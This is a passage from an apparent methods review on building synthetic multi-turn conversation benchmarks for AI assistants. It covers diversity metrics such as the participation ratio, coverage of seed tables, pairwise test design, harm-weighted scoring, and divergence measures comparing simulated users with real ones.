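Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 doesn't change the participation ratio, so it measures how variation is distributed but not how much there is. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) relies on a version of this property to compare survey answers from people and from language models, whose total variation differs. The property is a weakness for a benchmark builder, because a set of conversations that differ only in tiny ways can have a high ratio if the differences are unrelated to one another.

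The ratio also depends on the size of the set, because 51 points can vary in at most 50 directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate rule. With P texts and Q numbers in each embedding, it is:

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true ratio

If the true ratio is 45 and each embedding has 1,024 numbers, the measured ratio will be about 23 for 51 conversations and about 40 for 401. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the larger set was much more varied, even though both came from the same generator. The rule assumes large samples and embeddings of similar length, so it's better for spotting the problem than for correcting it exactly. Chun and colleagues also provide a corrected formula.

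The usual precaution is to compare sets of equal size and length. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) does this for long conversations between language models. To test whether the conversations became less varied over time, the researchers cut the early and late parts into blocks with the same number of tokens, drew ten blocks from each part 200 times, and averaged the Vendi Scores. The averages were 7.2 out of a possible 10 for the early parts and 7.0 for the late ones, a small drop that neither length nor sample size can explain.

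### The German clinical dialogues

Stolte and Fetzer compared two sets of their own dialogues. The first has 51 dialogues, which they generated before adding the variation settings and the planner that orders the topics. The second has 401 and was generated with both. They embedded every sentence, averaged the embeddings within each dialogue and analysed the resulting points. To compare sets of equal size, they drew 51 dialogues from the larger set 200 times.

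| | Without variation settings | With variation settings |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio at 51 dialogues | 9.2 | 23.3 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 28 | 34 |
| Mean distance between dialogues | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Mean distance from the centre | 0.062 | 0.053 |
| Average length in words | 846 | 652 |
| Field accuracy after fine-tuning | 57.5% | 64.8% |

The participation ratio was about two and a half times as high with the variation settings. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance in choosing the 51 dialogues, since most of the repeated draws had ratios between 20.3 and 26.3. But the dialogues without the settings were slightly further apart on average.

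Both results can be true. A set of cooking conversations about hurried weeknight dinners and elaborate wedding banquets would have large distances between conversations, but nearly all the variation would lie along one line from simple to grand. Adding diets, moods and levels of skill would create new directions of variation without necessarily moving the conversations further apart. Stolte and Fetzer interpret their results this way. A builder who had measured only mean distance would have concluded that the variation settings made the dialogues slightly less diverse.

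The participation ratio can also mislead. When Stolte and Fetzer added the 51 older dialogues to the 401 newer ones, the ratio fell from 41.5 to 31.1, even though the combined set still contained all the newer dialogues. The older dialogues formed a separate cluster, and the gap between the two clusters became one dominant direction of variation. Adding a group of unusual but important conversations to a benchmark could lower its participation ratio in the same way.

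Length complicates the comparison further. Averaging over many sentences evens out their differences, so longer dialogues are closer together. When Stolte and Fetzer used only eight sentences from each dialogue instead of about 71, the mean distance from the centre nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.151. The participation ratio of the 401 dialogues also rose, from 41.5 to 59.3, probably because an average of eight sentences contains more random noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which analyses averaged embeddings inside language models, explains that such noise spreads over all directions and so inflates the ratio.

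This was enough to reverse a ranking in a comparison with MedDialog, a collection of short exchanges between real doctors and patients. The real exchanges had a higher ratio than the full-length synthetic dialogues (53.0 against 41.5), but a lower ratio than the same dialogues cut to eight sentences (53.0 against 59.3). The difference in length between the two synthetic sets is much smaller and probably can't account for a ratio two and a half times as high. It can't explain the distances either, because the longer dialogues should have been closer together, but they were further apart.

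A more serious problem is that the older set used an earlier version of the medical form, so some of the gap may come from the form rather than the variation settings. Stolte and Fetzer also used only one embedding model, and the ratio does not show what the extra directions represent. Some could reflect clinically important differences, such as a patient's symptoms and risks, and others a Berlin accent or small talk at the start.

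The fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence that the extra variety was useful. Stolte and Fetzer trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus, to fill in the medical form from a transcript. They trained one copy on the 51 older dialogues and another on 51 of the newer ones, then tested both on 28 dialogues that people had acted out from generated scripts. The untrained model filled in 52.5% of the fields correctly. Training on the older dialogues raised this to 57.5%, and training on the newer ones raised it to 64.8%. The copy trained on the newer dialogues did better on 22 of the 28 test dialogues.

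The gap of 7.3 points had an estimated range of 4.5 to 10.4, so the choice of test dialogues alone is unlikely to explain it. But each copy was trained only once, and another run might have given a different gap. The newer generator also produced the test scripts, which may have favoured the copy trained on its dialogues. The experiment is also about training, and varied dialogues can teach a model more without being a better test of one, although a set too narrow to teach the whole form would probably be too narrow to test it.

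### Ratings by a judge model

A language model can also read the whole set and rate its diversity. In *Bloom*, the model that writes the final report also gives the set a diversity score from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this score follows the diversity setting, the fraction of scenarios that are new ideas. They generated six sets of 50 five-turn conversations about users' delusions, each with a different setting, and didn't tell the judge the settings. They report that the ratings matched the settings well, but don't give a correlation. For the less diverse sets, the judge gave the same rating in all three repetitions.

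This shows that the judge can recognise repetition that the researchers put there on purpose. At a low setting, most of the conversations are variants of a few scenarios, which a careful reader would also notice. Diversity collapse is harder to recognise. At the highest setting, the ideation model has to write 50 separate scenarios, but they may still resemble one another, so the setting is an upper limit on diversity, like the number of combinations in a seed table. If a judge gave such a set a high score, the score would match the setting but overstate how diverse the conversations are.

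A harder test would use sets whose faults the builder knows. For example, the judge could rate 50 cooking conversations with different users, dishes and occasions, all of which involve a nut allergy, and then 50 that look more alike but cover ten diets. The builder could also use these sets to check which other measures to trust for this purpose. The first set would probably score better on word overlap, but the entropy of its diets would be 0, compared with close to 1 for the second.

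## Do the conversations cover the situations the benchmark is meant to represent?

A set of conversations spread evenly over ten diets may still leave out an eleventh that matters. Coverage depends on the range of situations the benchmark is meant to represent, so the builder has to define that range before measuring coverage. The range can be narrow. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests a single pattern, in which a user asks a series of related questions, so it doesn't need to include angry customers.

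A benchmark can miss a situation in three ways. The seed table may have no row for it. The table may have a row, but none of the conversations generated from it pass the quality checks. Or a conversation may drift into a different situation and still pass, so the builder's records list it under a row it no longer represents.

### Three checks on one small set

Suppose a cooking benchmark combines four diets with two tasks, and the builder generates ten conversations for each of the eight combinations. In this table of invented counts, "accepted" is the number of conversations that passed the quality checks, grouped by their original seeds. "Labelled" is the number a reader assigned to each combination after reading the same 54 conversations without seeing the seeds.

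| Diet | One recipe, accepted | One recipe, labelled | Weekly plan, accepted | Weekly plan, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Kosher | 9 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Kidney disease | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | – | 2 | – | 0 |

Counting the accepted conversations shows that one cell, weekly plans for kidney disease, is empty. This check takes almost no work, but it has to come after filtering.

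The blind labels also show that some conversations drifted from their seeds. All six conversations meant to plan a week of kosher meals ended up covering just one recipe each, perhaps because the assistant asked which dinner to start with and the user discussed only Friday's. In two of the kidney disease conversations, the user asked for a low-salt soup and never mentioned kidneys. The builder should compare each conversation's label with its seed, since drift in opposite directions can leave the totals unchanged.

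Neither check can find a diet missing from the table. To find one, the builder has to sort examples from an outside source, such as 200 real cooking questions, with "none of these" as an option. If 12 of them come from people cooking for someone who has trouble swallowing, the table needs another row. The intended range then has ten cells, and the labelled conversations represent six of them. Coverage was 100% according to the seed table, 88% after counting accepted conversations and 75% after blind labelling, and it falls to 60% when the missing diet is included.

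*Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* describes "intent collapse", in which a generator working from an agent's documents writes mostly about the most prominent topic. For a general support assistant, scenarios from an existing tool covered 15.7% of a reference list of 127 user queries. A system that aimed each new round at capabilities that still had no scenarios covered 86.6%.

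### The grid behind TurnFlow

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, built a benchmark of 490 scenarios by crossing nine domains with five types of challenge. The domains come from real conversations, including two large public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The challenge types describe what makes the user's requirements hard to follow:

- In stateful scenarios, constraints on several people or things change during the conversation.
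- In scope creep, a request grows until it exceeds the user's means.
- In constraint collision, the answer has to satisfy limits that the user mentioned at different times.
- In preference override, a hard rule conflicts with something the user would like.
- In goal shift, the user moves on to practical details although an unresolved decision should stop the plan.

One scope-creep scenario involves a bakery with two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue. The owner wants to work with a nearby coffee shop, then adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering, an online shop and subscription boxes. In the last message, the owner asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the assistant has to point out that the bakery can't do all this.

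A language model turns each selected log into a scenario for one pairing of domain and challenge. Automatic checks reject scenarios that are incoherent, too easy or that give away the answer. Chen and colleagues also ran the judge 15 times on the responses of four models and dropped any scenario on which a verdict changed. These are the final counts:

| Domain | Stateful | Scope creep | Collision | Override | Goal shift |
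|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 72 |
| Food | 81 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Digital | 0 | 43 | 10 | 24 | 3 |
| Finance | 0 | 9 | 33 | 6 | 10 |
| Household | 0 | 2 | 15 | 24 | 6 |
| Travel | 4 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Events | 13 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Education | 2 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Health | 0 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

Nine of the 45 cells are empty. Food accounts for 81 of the 100 stateful scenarios, and careers account for 72 of the 114 goal-shift scenarios. The nine models tested passed between 87% and 96% of the stateful scenarios but only about 25% of the goal-shift ones on average. With so little overlap in domain, it's hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the challenge and how much from the domain.

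The counts also don't show why a cell is empty. Chen and colleagues draw the domains for each challenge type from a separate pool and reject implausible pairings, so some gaps are probably deliberate. But scope creep in food seems plausible, for example when a dinner for six grows into a buffet for sixty.

They measured drift on 40 scenarios with three kinds of user simulator. When a language model received the whole scenario and chose what to reveal, only three of the 40 conversations stayed faithful to the scenario. Fixed instructions for each turn raised this to 14, and their own simulator, BRIDGE, raised it to 35. In BRIDGE, a language model interprets the assistant's reply, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and the model puts that move into words.

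A conversation counted as faithful only if it revealed the important facts and ended with the intended test. This is stricter than checking the subject, because a conversation could be about the bakery throughout and still end before the owner asks for the rollout plan. Blind labellers should therefore record what a conversation tests as well as what it's about.

### Equivalence classes and boundary values

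Software testers have long had to choose a few tests from a huge number of possible inputs. One method is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat the same way, and test at least one input from each. Another is to test boundary values, which lie just on either side of the line between two classes.

*Generating Synthetic Multi-Turn Conversations For Scalable Functional Testing Of Conversational AI Systems* (Weller, Cai and Zhou, 2026) applies both methods to a system that decides insurance claims. Language models simulate the conversations, using personas to vary the users. For example, if a policy covers water damage only when the customer reports it within 30 days, claims within the limit form one class and late claims another, and the boundary values are day 30 and day 31. One persona might give the exact date of the damage, while another might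 say it happened the weekend after Easter. Weller and colleagues derive six design principles, but their results are preliminary and come from a first round of design, so the study is better evidence that the approach is workable than that it finds more faults.

In a conversation, the boundary can depend on what has already happened. *AdaT$^2$* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to raise the daily cash limit on a debit card. The agent should treat the request differently if it has already raised the limit in the last 24 hours. A seed for this test therefore has to specify the history as well as the request.

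Some boundaries also take several turns to reach. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) first chat with an agent to map its workflow, then write tests for each point on the map. One test might check whether an airline agent cancels a booking before the customer has confirmed. For four agents, the tests covered between 38.8 and 46.0 distinct boundaries on average. When the test generator received only a summary of the map instead of a specific point to test, its tests covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer.

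A builder shouldn't rely on the generator to find the exact boundary. *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (2025) found that GPT identified the right classes for ordinary programs, but that people chose values closer to the boundaries. Writing "day 31" into the seed is safer than asking for a claim that is slightly late.

If an agent has a written policy, its rules can serve as the list of situations to cover. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) measures the share of rules that at least three test tasks challenge. A task challenges a rule if, for example, the user asks to remove a passenger from a booking when the policy forbids changing the number of passengers. The paper doesn't count tasks in which a rule merely applies, because almost every task involves most of the rules, so nearly any benchmark would get full marks.

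On the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a handwritten benchmark, coverage was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. Claude found 19 violations in total, an average of 0.38 per task. Covering a rule takes three violations, so 50 such tasks could cover six rules at most. The gap between the judges suggests that the exact percentage isn't very reliable, but both found that fewer than half of the rules had enough tests. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable rulebook, so its builder has to get the list of what to test from somewhere else.

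### Covering every pair

Pairwise coverage is a compromise between full crossing and random sampling. It requires every pair of values from different columns to appear together in at least one test. In an example from *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026), ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair.

For the sycophancy part of *FIGS*, crossing all seven rules, six domains and three severity levels gives 126 combinations. Pairwise coverage needs only 42, one for each pairing of a rule and a domain, if the builder rotates the severity levels so that every rule and every domain appears with all three. Two thirds of the combinations then never appear. If an assistant gives way only when a user presses hard about a serious health matter, the set could easily miss that failure.

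The guarantee also depends on what counts as a column. In *FIGS*, for example, the severity levels combine the stakes with the user's persistence, so no set of pairs can separate the two. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, similarly notes that splitting a change to an input into its type and its strength allows a smaller set of tests but guarantees fewer combinations.

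The same work measures a set of tests by how many failures it exposes, because earlier research on neural networks found that activating more neurons didn't reliably reveal more defects. Covering more cells in a benchmark may not reliably reveal more failures either. Two assistants may treat the cases in an equivalence class differently even when they're the same under the specification, so one conversation per cell is a minimum.

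### Gaps in the answer key

A conversation can represent the right situation and still have an incomplete answer key. In *MTR-SUITE*, Ruan, Abudula and colleagues (2026) look for this fault in benchmarks for conversational retrieval, where a system has to find a document that answers the user's latest question. Annotators often write a question from one document and mark only that document as correct. If another document answers the question just as well, a system that finds it loses points.

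In their audit, a language model sees the marked document among several similar ones and picks the most relevant. If the model consistently prefers another document, the answer key is probably incomplete. People checked 300 cases in which the model had found an unmarked document relevant, and agreed with the model in 98% of them. This is strong evidence of missing answers, but a benchmark could pass the audit and still leave out most of the situations that users face.

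Earlier benchmarks have either gradual topic changes or no planned ones, so Ruan and colleagues added abrupt changes to their new benchmark, MTR-Bench. Its assistant replies average 87 tokens, which is longer than in most of the other benchmarks but less than a fifth of the roughly 464 tokens they found in real chats. Its subjects come from Wikipedia, with 5.8% about pets and animals and 2.0% about computers and electronics. That mix may not match what people ask assistants about.

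### Comparing a seed table with real use

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 questions that people asked chatbots about climate change with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA. ClimaQA had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. About 60% of its questions asked for a fact, around 40 percentage points more than among users' questions, which more often sought advice or help with writing.

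The difference in what users wanted remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science. Adding rows for policy and energy would therefore fix only part of the problem. The table would also need a column for the user's purpose.

Taking a benchmark's domains from real conversations doesn't make their proportions realistic. TurnFlow took its domains this way, and its grid has 88 scenarios about food and 27 about health. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. They found that health made up 10.1% of conversations in India and 17.3% in Brazil.

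They sorted these conversations using OpenAI's list of 24 topics, and again using a program that grouped similar conversations without a list. The program's groups were often more specific than OpenAI's topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's broad category of practical guidance doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. A builder who checks a seed table against such categories could find every category covered and still have no seeds about symptoms or religious practice.

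Real conversations can also fit more than one row of a topic table. One of the researchers read conversations in which users mainly expressed feelings or reflections, 100 from each country, and nearly all of them also contained a request. For example, a user in Nigeria had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do. A table with one row for emotional support and another for consumer advice would probably not produce a conversation like this.

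### Why public logs are an imperfect reference

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, compared 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat with OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT users worldwide:

| | WildChat, Australia | OpenAI, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
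| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Australians may use ChatGPT differently, but the way WildChat collects conversations probably explains some of the gap. It offers free chatbots on a website for AI developers in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt $\neq$ Adapt*, compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. They also found many WildChat prompts that followed identical templates and seemed to come from programs. To avoid most of these, they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, whereas the Australian sample runs to July 2025.

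Other sources have different biases. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to share through public links, which probably excludes most embarrassing or confidential ones. Donated histories partly avoid this, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their participants on a site for paid online tasks. This may be one reason earning money online was among the five largest groups in India and Pakistan.

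Company data covers far more people, but usually gives only totals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Any reference also goes out of date, and one based on a single month may reflect seasonal use, such as studying for exams. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of school holidays. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the release of a new image model in April 2026.

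Even a perfect log of real conversations can't guarantee coverage, because the benchmark's builder still decides what to keep and score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, which draws on more than a million real conversations but scores only one response per task. WildBench therefore can't test how an assistant reacts when a user rejects its answer.

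Testers can find some gaps without logs. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) breaks a model's internal activity into concepts and checks which ones a benchmark activates. In prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and refusing inappropriate requests was among the worst-covered. This method can suggest new rows for a table, but only for concepts the model has already learned.

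### Common situations or serious ones

Suppose the builder had perfect usage data. It still wouldn't settle whether the benchmark should match it.

The argument for matching test conversations to real ones is that people should be able to tell from a score how an assistant will do in ordinary use. Without real use as a reference, builders tend to test what they find interesting or easy to grade, as the climate benchmark's builders did. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that tests designed mainly in English that separate emotional support from practical tasks will miss the typical conversation in the countries they studied.

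The argument against sampling topics in proportion to how often they occur is that rare situations can do the most damage. Bad advice about a visa, for example, can lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country, while a mistake about a football team rarely matters. Ma and colleagues found 1,288 conversations that referred to Australian institutions, places or culture. Of these, 329 were about culture and media, 35 about healthcare and 12 about immigration. If a builder drew 200 conversations in the same proportions, about two would concern immigration, and there's a 15% chance that none would.

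Common situations may also be too easy to distinguish good assistants from mediocre ones. Chen and colleagues chose types of challenge they consider common in real conversations, but they describe TurnFlow as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such challenges occur.

But if a benchmark contains only emergencies, so that every user with a headache has a brain haemorrhage, an assistant that sends everyone to hospital will get a perfect score. The benchmark also needs ordinary cases that look similar to the serious ones, so that an assistant loses points for overreacting. Someone has to decide which situations are serious, because no log records that.

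### Two scores from one set

A builder doesn't have to choose between these aims when generating conversations. The set can contain enough of each situation to measure it separately, and weights can then combine the results in different ways. In this invented example, each situation has 100 conversations, and the harm of a failure is relative to a failure on an ordinary request:

| Situation | Share of real use | Harm per failure | Assistant A passes | Assistant B passes |
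|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 90% | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Food allergy | 9% | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Kidney disease | 1% | 200 | 40% | 85% |

If wᵢ is a situation's share of real use, pᵢ the pass rate and hᵢ the harm per failure, the two scores are:

Expected pass rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Expected harm = Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢ

A is better for the typical user, with an expected pass rate of 0.90 × 95 + 0.09 × 90 + 0.01 × 40 = 94%, compared with 90% for B. But B is much safer, because in 1,000 real conversations it would cause 90 + 180 + 300 = 570 units of harm, compared with 45 + 180 + 1,200 = 1,425 for A.

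The harm values are judgements, so the builder should publish them and check how much the result depends on them. Here, B causes less harm overall as long as a failure involving kidney disease is more than ten times as bad as an ordinary one. People who disagree about whether it is 50 or 500 times as bad can therefore still agree that B is safer.

Equal groups make the expected pass rate somewhat less precise. For assistant A, the standard error of that rate (the typical size of a chance error) is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the builder had divided the same 300 conversations according to real use. But that division would have included only three conversations about kidney disease, which would have raised the standard error for that group from 5 points to 28.

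Weights correct for how often a situation occurs, but not for how hard the builder made it. *MultiChallenge* keeps only conversations that at least three of six models fail, and TurnFlow rejects scenarios that are too easy. If the 100 conversations about kidney disease had gone through such a filter, the builder could infer little from a 40% pass rate about how often the assistant fails real kidney patients, whatever weight those conversations received. The builder would need a sample of conversations from before the filter to estimate that.

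## Do simulated users behave as variously as real ones?

A benchmark can have the right share of conversations about kidney disease and still misrepresent how patients behave. A real patient might type "low potassium dinner", reject the first answer with "no bananas" and then leave. If every simulated patient explains the diagnosis in full sentences and thanks the assistant for each recipe, the benchmark doesn't test how assistants handle curt patients.

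Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole groups of real and simulated users. Judging conversations one at a time can reward sameness, because a simulator does best by always playing the most convincing user it can. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* discusses a test in which judges compared a person with a GPT model and picked the model as the human 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two had been indistinguishable, so the judges could tell them apart quite well but mislabeled them.

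### From conversations to distributions

The method has five steps:

1. Mehri and colleagues take 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, with a summary by GPT-4o of what each user wanted.
2. A user simulator receives one of these goals and pursues it with an assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. Its prompt says that users make typos, find typing a chore and reveal information over several turns.
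3. A language model describes how each user behaved, whether real or simulated, under six headings.
4. The researchers embed the descriptions, and a clustering program sorts them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
5. The researchers calculate what share of the real users and what share of the simulated users fall into each group, and compare the two sets of shares.

Four of the six headings, or facets, describe the whole conversation: how users make requests, how they respond to answers, what background they give and how they write. The other two classify each message by its function, using two existing schemes. DAMSL records, for example, whether a message accepts or rejects what came before. The other scheme, adapted from the dialogue dataset by Rastogi and colleagues, uses labels such as "inform", "request" and "thank".

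The descriptions of users have to leave out the subject of the conversation. A user who gives a short instruction and adds a new condition after each reply gets much the same description whether they asked for a Python script or a wedding speech.

### Forward and backward divergence

Suppose there were only three groups. Among real users, 50% explain the whole request at the start, 30% reveal it bit by bit and 20% give curt orders. Among simulated users, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another. With P for the real shares and Q for the simulated ones, the forward divergence is:

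KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.25

The backward divergence swaps the two:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.20

The divergences use natural logarithms. The forward divergence shows where the simulator misses behaviour. Curt orders are the rarest behaviour here but add the most to this divergence (0.28), because simulated users give them only a quarter as often as real ones. The backward divergence shows where the simulator overdoes or invents behaviour, and nearly all of this divergence comes from users who explain everything at once.

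If some real users gave curt orders and no simulated user did, only the forward divergence would be infinite. If some simulated users wrote thank-you poems and no real user did, only the backward divergence would be infinite. To avoid infinite values, Mehri and colleagues add a small amount to every group before calculating either divergence, which also makes both smaller.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines the two kinds of error. It compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them (here 65%, 22.5% and 12.5%) and averages the two resulting KL divergences. In the example, this gives (0.049 + 0.059) / 2 ≈ 0.054. The result is 0 for identical shares and about 0.69 if the two sets have no group in common.

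### Results for 24 simulators

Two groups of real users also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table gives JS divergences from real users for this comparison group and for six of the 24 simulators:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
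| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulator was almost nine times as far from real users as other real users were. Every simulator had a wider gap on writing. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 8B came closer to real users on coding than Llama 3.3 70B did.

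Results for the separate facets show where the gap comes from. These are the JS divergences for coding:

| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Background given | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
| DAMSL functions | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
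| Function labels | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made requests much as real users do, but hardly ever wrote like them. (The last row is harder to interpret, because even two groups of real users differed widely on it.) Groups of mostly real users had descriptions such as terse, transactional and authoritative, while groups of mostly Gemini's users featured friendliness, thanks and formal pleasantries. Gemini did reproduce some kinds of resistance, including rejecting a proposed solution and asking for an alternative.

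*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using simpler counts. Simulators repeated the tasks from 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including health, travel and song writing. Real users wrote an average of 150 words over a whole conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to be a human user. Simulated users also revealed more about their relationships and plans, and expressed joy more often. GPT-5.2 made language errors at about the same rate as people, so adding typos doesn't do much to make a simulator behave like a real user.

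A standard measure of vocabulary would have hidden the problem, because the prompted simulators scored about twice as high as real users for lexical diversity (between 112 and 153, compared with 59).

### How far to trust the measurement

Mehri and colleagues checked their groups by showing 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups make sense. But the students read only the descriptions, so the check doesn't show how accurately the language model described the conversations.

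The measured divergence depends heavily on the description step. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.059 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.427 to 0.042. Real and simulated users had the same goals, so their conversations used similar words about similar subjects, which hid the differences in behaviour. UserLM-8b ranked seventh of the 24 on coding when descriptions were embedded, but last when raw text was. On writing, the gap was smaller with raw text but still visible, with Gemini's divergence at 0.319.

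A builder who compares a benchmark with real chats by embedding whole conversations could therefore conclude that the simulated users are realistic when only their topics are.

The difference in assistants is a possible confounder. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen, and people behave differently when an assistant makes different mistakes. The comparison between real users can't reveal this effect, because both groups used ChatGPT. But the effect probably doesn't explain everything, since a simulated user who opens with a greeting does so before the assistant has replied.

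### Why a better topic table is not enough

The simulators had one goal from each real conversation, so the mix of tasks already matched real use about as closely as a seed table could, but the gap between simulated and real users' behaviour remained. Adding rows for kidney disease or swallowing problems gives a benchmark more situations, but the same chatty, well-organised user may appear in all of them.

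More detailed seeds might help somewhat. A one-sentence goal leaves out what the person has already tried or why they are in a hurry, and Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that simulators given such context might do better. But communication style was one of the widest gaps between simulated and real users, and more detail about the problem doesn't specify how the user writes, such as in three-word replies. The seed table therefore needs columns for behaviour as well as content.

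### Personas

Many builders give simulated users personas to vary their behaviour. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) tested this using the same 5,000 coding conversations and the same measure. The researchers gave each simulated user a random persona from a set of PersonaHub personas suited to coding. The JS divergence got slightly worse for four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the share of real behaviour groups that contained at least one simulated user fell from 63% to 59%.

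Fitting the persona to the task doesn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues generated a persona for each scenario, such as an adult who had just learned they had type 2 diabetes, all three models wrote even more than with the generic instruction to be a human user. GPT-4o-mini went from 418 words per conversation to 524, Gemma 3 from 309 to 412, and GPT-5.2 from 659 to 2,102, which is 14 times as much as real users wrote. A simulator given a biography seems to bring it into the conversation, as Srinivas and colleagues also noticed when very specific personas derailed their conversations.

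A short persona has the opposite weakness. As *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* points out, a few traits describe a large group of people rather than an individual. If a builder runs "retired nurse, 68, diabetic" twice, the model has to make up everything else, and it may produce a widow who lives alone in one run and a grandmother cooking for eight in the other. Both fit the persona, but if the user has to stay the same over several sessions, the builder must add each invented fact to the prompt for the next one.

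The tests by Li and Gupta and by Geng and colleagues suggest that personas are still a good source of varied content. But they are a poor way to control behaviour, because knowing that someone is a retired nurse doesn't help much in predicting whether she'll correct a chatbot or give up.

Some builders write personas that specify behaviour directly. *UserSWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, defines eight types of user by combining two ways of reporting a problem with four ways of handling the diagnosis. The user describes the symptom either precisely or vaguely, and then offers no diagnosis, tentatively suggests the right one, or starts from a mistaken one. The mistaken diagnosis comes in two versions, which differ in how the user responds to disagreement. If the problem were a failed cake, the precise report might be that the middle sank after 20 minutes, the vague one that it came out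 badly, and the mistaken diagnosis that the eggs were too small. The builders designed the eight types themselves, then used real coding sessions to decide how often each should occur.

### Behaviours mined from real conversations

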